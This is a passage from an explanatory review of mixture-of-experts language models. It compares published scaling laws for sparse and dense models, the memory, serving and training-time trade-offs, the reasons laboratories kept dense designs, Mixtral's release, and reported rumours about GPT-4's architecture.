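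Clark and colleagues recommended using experts in any model that uses up to 1.3 billion parameters per token, the largest size in their main experiment. They suggested S-BASE routing, 64 or 128 experts, one expert per token, and expert layers in at least half of the network's layers. They also urged researchers to test new routing methods at several sizes and look for one with a smaller c. They expected experts to help in models of more than 900 billion parameters and hoped their results would speed up adoption. Two years later, other researchers were citing the paper as evidence that dense models might perform better at large scale.

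### What the prediction rested on

The S-BASE cut-off was extrapolated to about 720 times the size of the largest model in the main experiment. The researchers acknowledged that an error in the second decimal place of b would move the cut-off by orders of magnitude. A change of 0.01 in b would have put the RL-R cut-off at 9 billion parameters. They also trained one larger RL-R model, with 64 experts and about 7 billion parameters used per token, and it still beat its dense counterpart by a wide margin.

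The DeepMind team had trained every model in the main experiment on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. That is about 8,700 tokens per parameter for the smallest dense model and 100 for the largest. For a model at the S-BASE cut-off it would be 0.14, and no one would train a model that large on so little text. In 2022, another DeepMind team with many of the same members published the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had also modeled the effect of data on loss. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws for sparse models and lists the DeepMind law as the only one that omits the number of training tokens.

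Clark and colleagues also wrote that their values held only at 130 billion tokens and that they expected the cut-offs to rise with longer training. In a small experiment, they trained 15-million-parameter HASH models for four times as long, and the loss fell by 0.05 in the dense model and by 0.07 in the model with 512 experts. This supported their expectation, since longer training increased the advantage of experts, at least at the smallest size.

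The researchers sent each token to one expert by default but also tested two and four. Using more experts per token gave a lower loss per training step, but not for the same compute. One formula fitted all three settings once the researchers expressed it in compute and total parameters, so the default seems to have done little harm. However, they never varied the size of an expert, which was always as large as the dense block it replaced, as in the Google models.

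### Smaller experts and varied training length

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied both expert size and training length in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They defined granularity as the hidden size of the dense feed-forward block divided by the hidden size of one expert. At a granularity of 1, each expert is as large as the dense block. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth of that size, the layer has eight times as many experts, and each token uses eight instead of one. The experts have the same number of weights in total and do the same amount of arithmetic per token, but the router can combine them in many more ways.

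The researchers, most of them in Warsaw, trained over 100 models on 16 to 130 billion tokens, with granularities from 1 to 16. Following DeepMind's advice, they gave every sparse layer 64 times the weights of the dense block. They fitted this law:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is now the total number of parameters, excluding vocabulary tables, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and smaller experts reduce it. The third is the loss added by finite data. The dense version has no granularity term.

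| Coefficient | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | 2.1 | none |
| γ | 0.58 | none |
| c | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Raising the granularity from 1 to 16 lowers the numerator of the sparse model's size term by about 8%, from 20.2 to 18.5. Splitting experts further cannot bring it below 18.1.

Splitting experts also adds computation, because the router has to score more of them. In one small model, a granularity of 8 gave the best loss for a given training time, and at 16 the extra routing time outweighed the gain. Very small experts in a narrow network also raised the loss itself. Larger models can accommodate a larger router, so the recommended granularity rises with the compute budget, from 8 for a model that uses 100 million parameters per token to 64 for one that uses a trillion.

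When the researchers chose the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget, the advantage of sparse models grew with scale. A sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. They concluded that sparse models are more efficient at any size, which contradicted the DeepMind forecast.

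### Which change mattered

Krajewski and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to training length. They argued that if researchers keep enlarging models without adding data, both mixture-of-experts and dense models become badly undertrained, and the dense model eventually performs better. Their coefficients can be used to check this. The table gives the percentage by which 64 experts lower the loss, compared with a dense model that uses the same number of parameters per token and trains on the same number of tokens. The second column uses the DeepMind law for S-BASE, and the rest use the 2024 law. "DeepMind's settings" means full-size experts and 130 billion tokens, and "small experts" means a granularity of 16. "Matched tokens" means the number of training tokens the 2024 paper recommends for each model size, from 4.4 billion to 7.9 trillion.

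| Parameters used per token | DeepMind law | 2024 law, DeepMind's settings | Small experts | Matched tokens | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 1 billion | 8.7 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 15.4 |
| 7 billion | 6.3 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 15.1 |
| 70 billion | 3.4 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0 | 13.7 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 14.1 |

The two laws nearly agree at 100 million parameters, but this may be partly luck because the groups used different text and routing. They diverge as the models grow, even when the 2024 law uses DeepMind's settings. Small experts add two to four percentage points, and matching the tokens to the model's size changes little. The 2024 law doesn't predict that dense models will overtake sparse ones at 130 billion tokens, so the fixed training length can't explain why the crossover disappears.

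The difference comes from the data term. At 130 billion tokens, it adds 1.04 to the dense model's loss and 0.72 to the sparse model's. Because the law adds its terms, the sparse model's 0.32 advantage from the data term is the same at every model size. The size terms are almost equal for models that use a billion parameters per token (1.20 for the dense model and 1.21 for the sparse one with full-size experts), and for larger models the dense model's term is slightly lower. The data term would be lower for the dense model only in training runs of roughly a thousand tokens or fewer.

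That data term comes from small models. The largest in the 2024 study had 3.7 billion parameters and, by the paper's formula, used only about 86 million of them per token. Applying the law to a model that uses a trillion parameters per token is a much longer extrapolation than DeepMind's. DeepMind also measured a decline directly between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the 2024 study had no models near the top of that range. The 2024 results are good evidence that small experts help and that a crossover is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that the advantage keeps growing.

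Much of the reported saving in compute comes from using small experts. With the rounded coefficients and full-size experts, a dense model would need about 11 times the compute to match a sparse one at a budget near 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and about 14 times at 5 × 10²⁵. With smaller experts at the recommended granularity, it would need about 22 and 35 times the compute. The saving can grow while the percentage difference in loss stays the same, because each further reduction in loss takes a dense model more compute.

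### Later tests of the trend

Abnar and colleagues ran a better test of whether fixed training length had caused the narrowing. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and sparsities, so a model that used fewer parameters per token trained on more tokens. When they compared the best model at each level of sparsity, sparser models had lower loss at every budget, and the benefit did not appear to shrink as the budget grew. This supports the idea that fixed training length caused much of the earlier narrowing, even though the 2024 coefficients don't show it.

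*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives a worst-case bound on the error of a sparse model. When size is measured in active parameters, the bound falls at the same rate as for a dense model, and adding experts mainly changes the constants. The bound alone gives no reason to expect the sparse advantage either to vanish or to keep growing. But it leaves out what the router learns about real text, so actual models can do better. The paper also cites a 2025 study that extended small experts to models of more than 50 billion parameters, as evidence that sparse models can match or exceed dense scaling at that size.

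### How sparse should a model be?

Once researchers no longer expected the advantage to vanish, they studied how sparse a model should be. Abnar and colleagues found that the answer depends on what the designer holds fixed. With a fixed compute budget and no limit on total size, the sparsest models were best. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but used fewer for each token, which left compute for more training tokens.

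When total size was fixed as well, an intermediate sparsity worked best. A sparser model of the same size uses fewer parameters per token, and past some point this hurts performance more than the extra training tokens help. The best sparsity rose with total size and approached 100% for the largest models. The paper reports in one place that the best sparsity falls as the compute budget grows, and in another that it rises. A decrease makes more sense, because a larger budget allows more active parameters to be trained on enough tokens.

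In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian and colleagues measured a sparse model's compute advantage over an equivalent dense one with a single number, efficiency leverage. Their law relates this leverage to the share of experts that run, the granularity and the compute budget. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha observe that this law and the one from Abnar and colleagues use essentially the same variables, apart from how they treat shared experts.

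Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fitted a new scaling law to sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion parameters active per token and up to 79 billion in total. At a fixed compute budget, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the limit of the range they studied, where 98.5% of the parameters were idle for any one token.

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict this. It covers more than 670 models trained with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Loss was lowest, and nearly flat, at 18 to 25 total parameters per active parameter, so 94 to 96% of a model's parameters were idle for any given token.

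| Study | What the researchers held fixed | Best sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute | The sparsest models |
| Abnar and colleagues | Training compute and total parameters | In between, rising with total size |
| Wan and colleagues | Training compute, with 8 of 288 experts running | 94 to 96% of parameters idle |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Training compute | 98.5% idle, the limit of the range |

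Most of this disagreement arises because the groups varied different things. Wan and colleagues always used 288 experts and ran eight of them, plus one shared expert. With those numbers fixed, the ratio of total to active parameters can change only if weights move between the expert layers and the rest of the network. By their formula, ratios of 18 to 25 mean that 55 to 77% of the active weights are in expert layers. They found the best way to divide a model between expert layers and the rest of the network, but this result doesn't rule out a gain from adding more experts.

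The best division of compute between experts and attention appears to depend on scale. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, varied the ratio of expert compute to attention compute while keeping the total per token fixed. The best ratio rose with the compute budget, but more slowly in sparser models. By their formula, it grows by about half for each tenfold increase in compute when a quarter of the experts run, and by about a third when one in 20 runs. A developer who kept a small model's proportions in a large one would therefore give the experts too little of the compute.

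The new laws also differ on granularity. Krajewski and colleagues recommended a granularity of 16 or more for models that use at least a billion parameters per token. In the Amazon experiments, the loss fell as granularity increased to 4, then leveled off or rose slightly at 8, although the fitted law predicted that it would keep falling.

Individual coefficients are even less reliable than the predictions. Abnar and colleagues found a negative exponent for the term that depends on sparsity alone, while Sarkar and colleagues found a positive one in a law of nearly the same form, though they defined sparsity slightly differently. The Amazon researchers explain that their data determined only two of their eleven coefficients individually, and that the other nine can change together with almost no effect on the fit.

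In all of these studies, the best models are very sparse when compute is the only constraint. Sarkar and colleagues found that the best sparsity was lower when they also accounted for the memory and communication limits of a real cluster.

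## Why many laboratories stayed with dense models

By early 2022, Google, Meta and DeepMind had all published results in which sparse models beat dense ones at equal compute, but many of the best-known language models of the next two years were still dense. A few of the reports on these models discuss the choice, and the main objections to mixture-of-experts models can be checked against later experiments.

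### What the laboratories said

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, a month before the GShard paper. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, sorted earlier work on larger models into three approaches: increasing parameters and compute together, increasing parameters alone (which included mixture-of-experts models), and increasing compute alone. They took the first, "straightforwardly making the neural net larger", and did not argue there against the second. The reason may be that OpenAI could forecast what a much larger dense model would gain, while researchers had not yet fitted a comparable scaling law for experts. The paper's list of contributions credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data.

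DeepMind's Chinchilla followed in March 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) cited their colleagues' pessimistic scaling law and wrote that the benefit of experts seems to diminish in very large models. They added that the law came from a fixed number of training tokens and might underestimate that benefit. They presented neither remark as the reason for making Chinchilla dense. They probably made it dense because they built it to test a prediction about size and training length against Gopher, an earlier dense model.

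Google's decision to make PaLM a dense model with 540 billion parameters is harder to understand. It announced PaLM four months after Du and colleagues had reported that GLaM, a sparse model, beat GPT-3 with half the compute per token. Google had the evidence and the engineers to build another sparse model. The memory that GLaM needed and the unstable training of some earlier sparse models may have discouraged it, but that is a guess from the circumstances.

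Meta also had its own evidence, from Artetxe and colleagues, at least five of whom later became core contributors to Llama 3. Llama 1 and Llama 2 were dense, and Llama 3 changed little in their design. Meta's Llama Team (2024) did explain the choice in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, writing that it chose a dense transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". The team listed managing complexity as one of three priorities, alongside data and scale. It also wrote that in preliminary experiments, the benefits of more complex architectures and training methods had not outweighed the complexity, though it did not name the architectures in that passage.

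Stability was a reasonable concern. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, almost 50 times as many as the largest Llama 2, and a failure late in a run of that size would be extremely expensive. Remedies existed by then. *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training* (Du, Gunter and colleagues at Apple, 2024) reported that large sparse models were sometimes unstable in the first few thousand steps, and that the router z-loss cured this. The *OLMoE* team trained a sparse model on 5 trillion tokens without a major spike in the loss, but that model had only 6.9 billion parameters and came out two months after the Llama 3 report. The team also found a problem that short trials would miss. Two ways of setting the initial weights looked equally good until about 450 billion tokens, when one of the runs began to diverge.

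The Llama Team's second argument is weaker. Llama 3 outperformed open sparse models such as Mixtral and Arctic, which the team took to suggest that dense architectures were not the limiting factor. Those models also differed from Llama 3 in data and training compute. The comparison therefore shows that a dense model can be excellent, but not what a mixture-of-experts model would have achieved with the same data and compute.

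### The same memory, used two ways

A sparse model has to keep all its experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At two bytes per parameter, the largest sparse model in Meta's 2021 study takes 2,200 GB, which requires at least 28 GPUs with 80 GB each. The dense model with similar compute per token takes 13 GB and fits on one.

That comparison holds compute per token fixed. A developer with a fixed amount of memory instead chooses between a dense model and a sparse one with the same total number of parameters. If both train on the same text, the dense model should be better, since it uses every parameter on every token. But the sparse model does less arithmetic per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute.

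Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters to find out which effect is larger. They fitted this law:

L = aE^δ N^(α + γ ln E) + bE^ω D^(β + ζ ln E) + c

Here N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the number of experts, adjusted as in the DeepMind law. The terms with γ and ζ let the benefit of experts change with model size and with training length. The law can therefore describe both DeepMind's finding that the benefit shrinks in larger models and the later finding that it grows with longer training.

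To check the predictions, the researchers compared a dense model with two sparse ones, each with 1.1 billion total parameters. The sparse models had two and four experts, ran one expert per token, and did 36% and 61% less arithmetic per token than the dense model, respectively. At equal training compute, both reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when it had trained past its compute-optimal length.

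The researchers also offer a rule of thumb that a sparse model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens, where E is the number of experts. This rule does not compare the models at equal compute. The four-expert model does 39% of the dense model's arithmetic per token, so training it on four times as many tokens takes 1.56 times the compute. The experiment is better evidence because it matched the compute.

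A sparse model also needs less memory for the text it is processing than a dense model of equal total size. While generating, a transformer stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, which together form the KV cache. The sparse model's cache is smaller because many of its parameters are in experts, leaving it with narrower or fewer layers. The next table gives the best number of experts according to the law, allowing for a 16,000-token cache and the compute used for inference.

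| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB, one consumer GPU | 80 GB, one data-center GPU | 640 GB, eight data-center GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

Dense models perform better when the compute budget for training is large relative to the available memory. A dense model that fills the memory can then train on far more text than is optimal for its size, so the extra tokens that a sparse model could process with the same compute would help little. The memory objection is therefore sound for a heavily trained model that has to run on one GPU, which is consistent with many small models still being dense. It is weaker for a flagship model that runs on a whole server. However, these recommendations extrapolate from small models, and Llama 3's compute budget was nearly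 40 times the largest in the table.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, after tuning the shapes of both the dense and sparse models. At equal total size and compute, the sparse models did best when they used about 20% of their parameters for each token. The 2-billion-parameter sparse models beat the dense model when that share was between about 15% and 48%. At 20%, the sparse model had a small lead of 0.0064 bits per character, but it needed 4.6 times as much text to get it.

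Text is also limited, so the researchers trained some sparse models on only as much distinct text as the dense model had used, repeating it until the compute matched. These models kept their lead in validation loss, but repetition hurt their knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the 7-billion-parameter sparse model scored 32.9% with fresh text and 24.6% with repeated text, about what guessing would give. A dense model with about twice the compute scored 31.3%. All three scores are low, so they are weak evidence about which architecture is better, but they give a developer who is short of text some reason to hesitate to use experts.

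The 20% figure held at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers believe it applies more widely. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, based on 446 experiments at Tencent, found instead that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows, so it would be unwise to apply the 20% figure to a flagship model.

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, reached conclusions that favor denser designs. Among models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, total parameters explained 93% of the variation in loss, and active parameters explained 64%. They advise developers to fill the available memory, run as many experts per token as the inference budget allows, and keep the number of experts low. However, they trained all the models behind this rule on the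 same number of tokens, so sparser models did not get extra training from the compute they saved. Ludziejewski and colleagues used the saved compute to train sparse models on more text, as did Li, Xuyang and colleagues, and this extra training is why the sparse models performed better in their tests.

### Why serving depends on the number of users

A model generates text one token at a time for each user, and the chip has to read the weights from memory at each step. A modern data-center GPU can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the chip is fully busy only if it uses each weight it reads for about 300 tokens. Servers process many users' requests together to get closer to that number.

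Using experts makes it harder to spread each read of the weights over many tokens. Suppose a layer has eight experts and each token uses two, so a single token needs a quarter of the expert weights. If routing is balanced and independent, the chance that a token skips a given expert is 3/4, and the chance that all 32 tokens in a batch skip it is (3/4)^32, or about 0.0001. The chip therefore reads nearly all the expert weights for the batch, but each expert processes only about eight of the 32 tokens.

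A dense block with the same arithmetic per token has a quarter of the weights, and all 32 tokens share them. The table compares the two on one chip. The last column counts the longer of reading time and computing time for each layer, excluding attention.

| Tokens processed together | Share of expert weights read | Average tokens per expert | Time relative to the dense block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
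| 4 | 68% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 32 | 99.99% | 8 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 100% | 75 | 4.0 |
| 600 | 100% | 150 | 2.0 |
| 1,200 | 100% | 300 | 1.0 |

The sparse layer is as fast as the dense block when serving one user, if it fits in memory. It is up to four times slower at medium batch sizes, because the chip spends its time reading weights that few tokens use. It is no longer slower by the time the batch reaches 1,200 tokens.

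A group of chips can hold 1,200 users' caches even if one chip can't. If eight GPUs hold one expert each and each GPU handles 150 users, every expert receives about 300 tokens per step, enough to keep its GPU busy. Sparser models need more users. DeepSeek V3 runs eight of its 256 routed experts for each token, so it needs 9,600 tokens at a time to give each expert 300. A company with millions of users can gather that many requests, but a university or a small firm with its own server usually can't. Whether a model is economical to serve therefore depends on the organization running it. The GPUs also have to send tokens to one another at every expert layer, which takes time not included in the table.

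### Fewer tokens, slower steps

Papers on sparse models usually report savings in FLOPs, but laboratories pay for hours of chip time. *OLMoE* reports both. It compares a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a sparse one with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total, each trained on 128 GPUs. The sparse model matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens, and so about a third of the FLOPs. But it processed only 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, because its extra parameters took up memory. By these figures, it reached the dense model's final performance about 1.9 times as fast (3 × 23,600/37,500), in about four hours instead of 7.5.

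Li, Xuyang and colleagues expected this kind of loss, so they included a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. That model narrowly beat their best 2-billion-parameter sparse model, by 0.0049 bits per character. A sparse model of that size would therefore lose its advantage if it used its chips about half as efficiently as the dense one.

Apple's comparison was designed from the start around elapsed time. For each model size, Du, Gunter and colleagues timed a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then gave the sparse models the same hours on the same chips. Each sparse model was a smaller dense model with experts added in every fourth layer. The sparse models took less time per step, so they trained for more steps.

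| Model | Seconds per step | English tasks | MMLU | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 12.6 billion | 2.94 | 57.3 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| 4.5 billion with 256 experts | 1.50 | 60.6 | 29.5 | 12.1 |
| Dense, 29.6 billion | 6.56 | 62.7 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| 6.4 billion with 64 experts | 1.85 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

In Apple's test, the sparse models came out ahead except on math at the largest size. Adding experts to a dense model of fixed size lengthened each step by only 6 to 17%, while the *OLMoE* figures imply 59%. Much of the difference probably comes from OLMoE having experts in every layer. Apple's results show that sparse models keep their training advantage when compared by actual training time, at least up to this size. The comparison doesn't account for the extra memory they need after training.

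In August 2026, Sarkar and colleagues accounted for communication time when choosing a model. By their estimate for 512 GPUs, the sparsest model, which had the lowest predicted loss for a given number of FLOPs, took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. Splitting experts into smaller pieces increased the time per operation more, by a factor of up to 2.66. Spreading the experts over the eight GPUs of one server helped, but spreading them over several servers slowed training, because data moves more slowly between servers.

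They then searched for the lowest predicted loss that 256 GPUs could reach in 20 days. The best model had 96 experts, ran two per token, and left 95.6% of its parameters idle. It used only 12.4% of the chips' theoretical speed. A less sparse candidate did 58% more arithmetic in the same 20 days but still had a higher predicted loss. Communication overhead limited how sparse a model should be, but the best model was still very sparse. However, the search excluded models with less than 70% of their parameters idle, so it shows how sparse a model should be on that cluster but not whether a dense one could compete.

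### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker proposed a broader explanation for cases like this one. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Fedus and colleagues said something similar about dense models in the Switch Transformer paper.

Hardware may partly explain why many laboratories stayed with dense models. GPUs are fastest at multiplying large matrices, and an expert layer requires many small multiplications instead. Sarkar and colleagues warn that treating those small multiplications as one large one can overstate a chip's efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

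But expert layers don't fit the hardware-lottery argument well. Shazeer and colleagues designed them for GPUs in 2017, and each expert is a small dense block. Google already had chips and software that suited sparse models, yet it still made PaLM dense. The argument is also hard to test, since nobody can rerun the decade with different chips.

Software mattered more than the phrase "hardware lottery" suggests. Du, Gunter and colleagues changed only how they divided a 64-expert model among 256 TPU cores, and the time per step fell from 1.98 to 1.05 seconds. In tests by Sarkar and colleagues, the best way of dividing a model among GPUs was up to 3.1 times as fast as the worst. A laboratory that divided its model poorly could easily have concluded that mixture-of-experts models weren't worth using.

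Some of the most useful tools for sparse models outside Google arrived in 2022. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE helped developers train and serve these models across many GPUs. MegaBlocks let each expert process however many tokens the router sent it, so developers no longer had to choose between dropping tokens and padding empty slots. *OLMoE* uses this dropless method. A lack of tools may well have kept smaller laboratories from using experts, but it doesn't explain why Meta stayed with dense models. By 2021, Meta had trained a sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters and released the code.

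### Easier gains from dense models

A simpler explanation, which does apply to Google and Meta, is that dense models were still improving quickly by easier means. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 dense models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' results, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, implied that both should grow a little over threefold. By that standard, the large models of the day were far too big for the roughly 300 billion tokens most of them had trained on.

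| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 560 GB | 140 GB |

Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same compute to train. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, and did better on a wide range of other tests.

A laboratory could get this improvement by training a smaller model on more text. It needed no router, balancing loss or new way of dividing the model among chips. The change also cut the memory and arithmetic needed to serve the model to a quarter, whereas adding experts would have increased the memory. In 2022, longer training was therefore the obvious option to try first.

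Meta's Llama Team continued to train its smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal, because this gave better models for the same amount of compute at inference. It attributed Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to more training compute.

This explanation fits the evidence better than the hardware lottery does, although few laboratories have published the internal comparisons that would settle the question. It explains why laboratories might delay adopting experts, but not why they would always prefer dense models, since a developer can train a sparse model for longer too. It also implies that experts should become more attractive as the easier gains run out, and by 2024 dense models were getting expensive. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model takes 810 GB, more than a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. According to the *OLMoE* paper,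 the model generated only about 100 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, even with several optimizations.

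## Mixtral, and turning trained dense models into sparse ones

On 8 December 2023, Mistral AI posted a download link for Mixtral 8x7B on Twitter without explanation. The company published a description three days later, as Willison (2023) recounts in *Mixtral of experts*. The Apache 2.0 license allowed anyone to use and modify the model, including commercially.

### The design of Mixtral

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with the same architecture as the company's dense Mistral 7B, except that a set of eight experts replaces every feed-forward block. In each of these sets, a router chooses two experts for each token, using the 2017 method without the noise. GShard had put experts in only half of its layers and used a more elaborate rule for the second expert.

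The name suggests 8 × 7 = 56 billion parameters, but only the feed-forward blocks come in eight versions. The published dimensions give this count:

| Part of the model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8 in each of 32 layers, 176 million weights each) | 45.1 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Attention | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Vocabulary tables | 0.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
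| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

Each expert is as large as the block it replaces, so Mixtral uses about 1.8 times as many parameters per token as Mistral 7B. It is also much less sparse than Google's models, using 28% of its parameters on each token, compared with about 12% for ST-MoE-32B.

Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with Meta's Llama 2 models, running every test themselves. The table shows the scores, in percent, on six of their twelve tests.

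| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral (13B active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.5 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 81.0 | 80.7 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 74.2 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 62.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.2 | 18.9 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 28.4 |

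Llama 2 70B beat Mixtral on three of the twelve benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.2 points, although the paper's abstract states that Mixtral matches or beats it on every one. Mixtral's biggest leads were in math and programming, and it used less than a fifth as many active parameters as Llama 2 70B.

Mistral AI's announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), claimed inference six times as fast as Llama 2 70B's. That is close to the 5.4-to-1 ratio of Llama's active parameters to Mixtral's. The Mixtral paper is more careful, noting that memory use depends on all 47 billion parameters and that routing adds overhead.

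These scores don't measure how much the experts helped. Mixtral beat Llama 2 13B, which has about the same number of active parameters, by 15 points on MMLU. But Mistral 7B, a dense model about half the size of Llama 2 13B, beat it by 7, so nearly half of Mixtral's lead must come from something else, such as better data. The rest may not all come from the experts either, because Mixtral used more computation per token than Mistral 7B and trained on a larger share of multilingual text. Mistral AI described its training data only as "extracted from the open Web", so outsiders couldn't train a matched dense model for comparison.

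Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral AI, and Diego de las Casas, who also worked on Mixtral, had co-written DeepMind's 2022 study predicting that experts would stop helping in large enough models. Mixtral doesn't contradict that study, because the lowest cut-off it predicted was 83 billion parameters per token, more than six times what Mixtral uses. The team didn't follow the study's advice to use 64 or 128 experts and run only one per token. Memory may be the reason, since 64 experts of Mixtral's size would have made a model of about 360 billion parameters.

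### A sparse model that outsiders could run

At two bytes per parameter, Mixtral takes about 93 GB of memory, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs. ST-MoE-32B would take 538 GB, and Meta's largest sparse model about four times that. Published results for sparse models had been good for years, but checking those results or building a product on the models required a cluster and specialized software.

Mistral AI also contributed code to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, so that vLLM could run the experts with the fast MegaBlocks routines. A company that already served dense models with vLLM could then try a sparse one without writing its own expert layer.

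On the LMSys leaderboard, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. On 22 December 2023 the chat version of Mixtral had a rating of 1121, against 1117 for the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1077 for Llama 2 70B's chat version and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. The four-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is too small to mean much, but a downloadable model was now rated about as highly as one that OpenAI sold. By the end of the month, an outside team had fine-tuned Mixtral for conversation in Chinese, as *Aurora* (2023) describes.

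Other developers reused the layout of eight experts with two active per token. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, chose it for their main experiments because several large public models had it, including Mistral AI's own Mixtral 8x22B and the Japanese Sarashina2-8x70B. Mistral AI retired Mixtral 8x7B in March 2025, according to the company's documentation page *Mixtral 8x7B*.

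Because the weights were public, anyone could also examine what the experts did. Jiang and colleagues expected some to specialize in subjects but found almost no sign of it. Scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts used the experts in nearly the same proportions. The patterns they found were closer to syntax. For example, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts. Consecutive tokens also tended to share an expert. In a middle layer, they had the same first-choice expert 24 to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% under random routing.

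### GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and the date of adoption

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its architecture. Two months earlier, Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, had argued that dense transformers were nearing a practical limit and that GPT-4 would get past it. George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, later claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, according to Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT-4 Architecture*.

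On 10 July 2023, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a fuller account, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). It was for paying subscribers, but its details soon leaked. According to the summary in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which ran at a time.

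The two accounts agree on the total (8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, and 16 × 111 billion is 1.78 trillion) but not on the number of experts. Their agreement is weak evidence for the total, because both could come from the same source. Some retellings also got the design wrong. That August, Willison (2023) passed on the rumor in *airoboros LMoE* as several models "each with a different specialty", which is not how the experts in a transformer layer work. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed the rumor. More than a year after the leak, *OLMoE* still wrote that GPT-4 was "reportedly" a mixture of experts.

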